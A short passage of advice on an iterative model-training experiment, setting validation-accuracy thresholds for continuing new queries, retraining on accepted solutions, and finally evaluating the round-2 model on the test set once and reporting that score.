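If validation accuracy reaches 57%, the new queries have probably helped, and the developer can continue with them until two rounds pass without a better score. If it falls to 52% again, repeated queries are not the main problem. The developer could then train the original model on the accepted solutions from rounds 1 and 2, to test whether continuing to train the same model caused the drop. If that doesn't beat 54% either, the developer should keep the round-2 model, run it on the test set once, and report that score.
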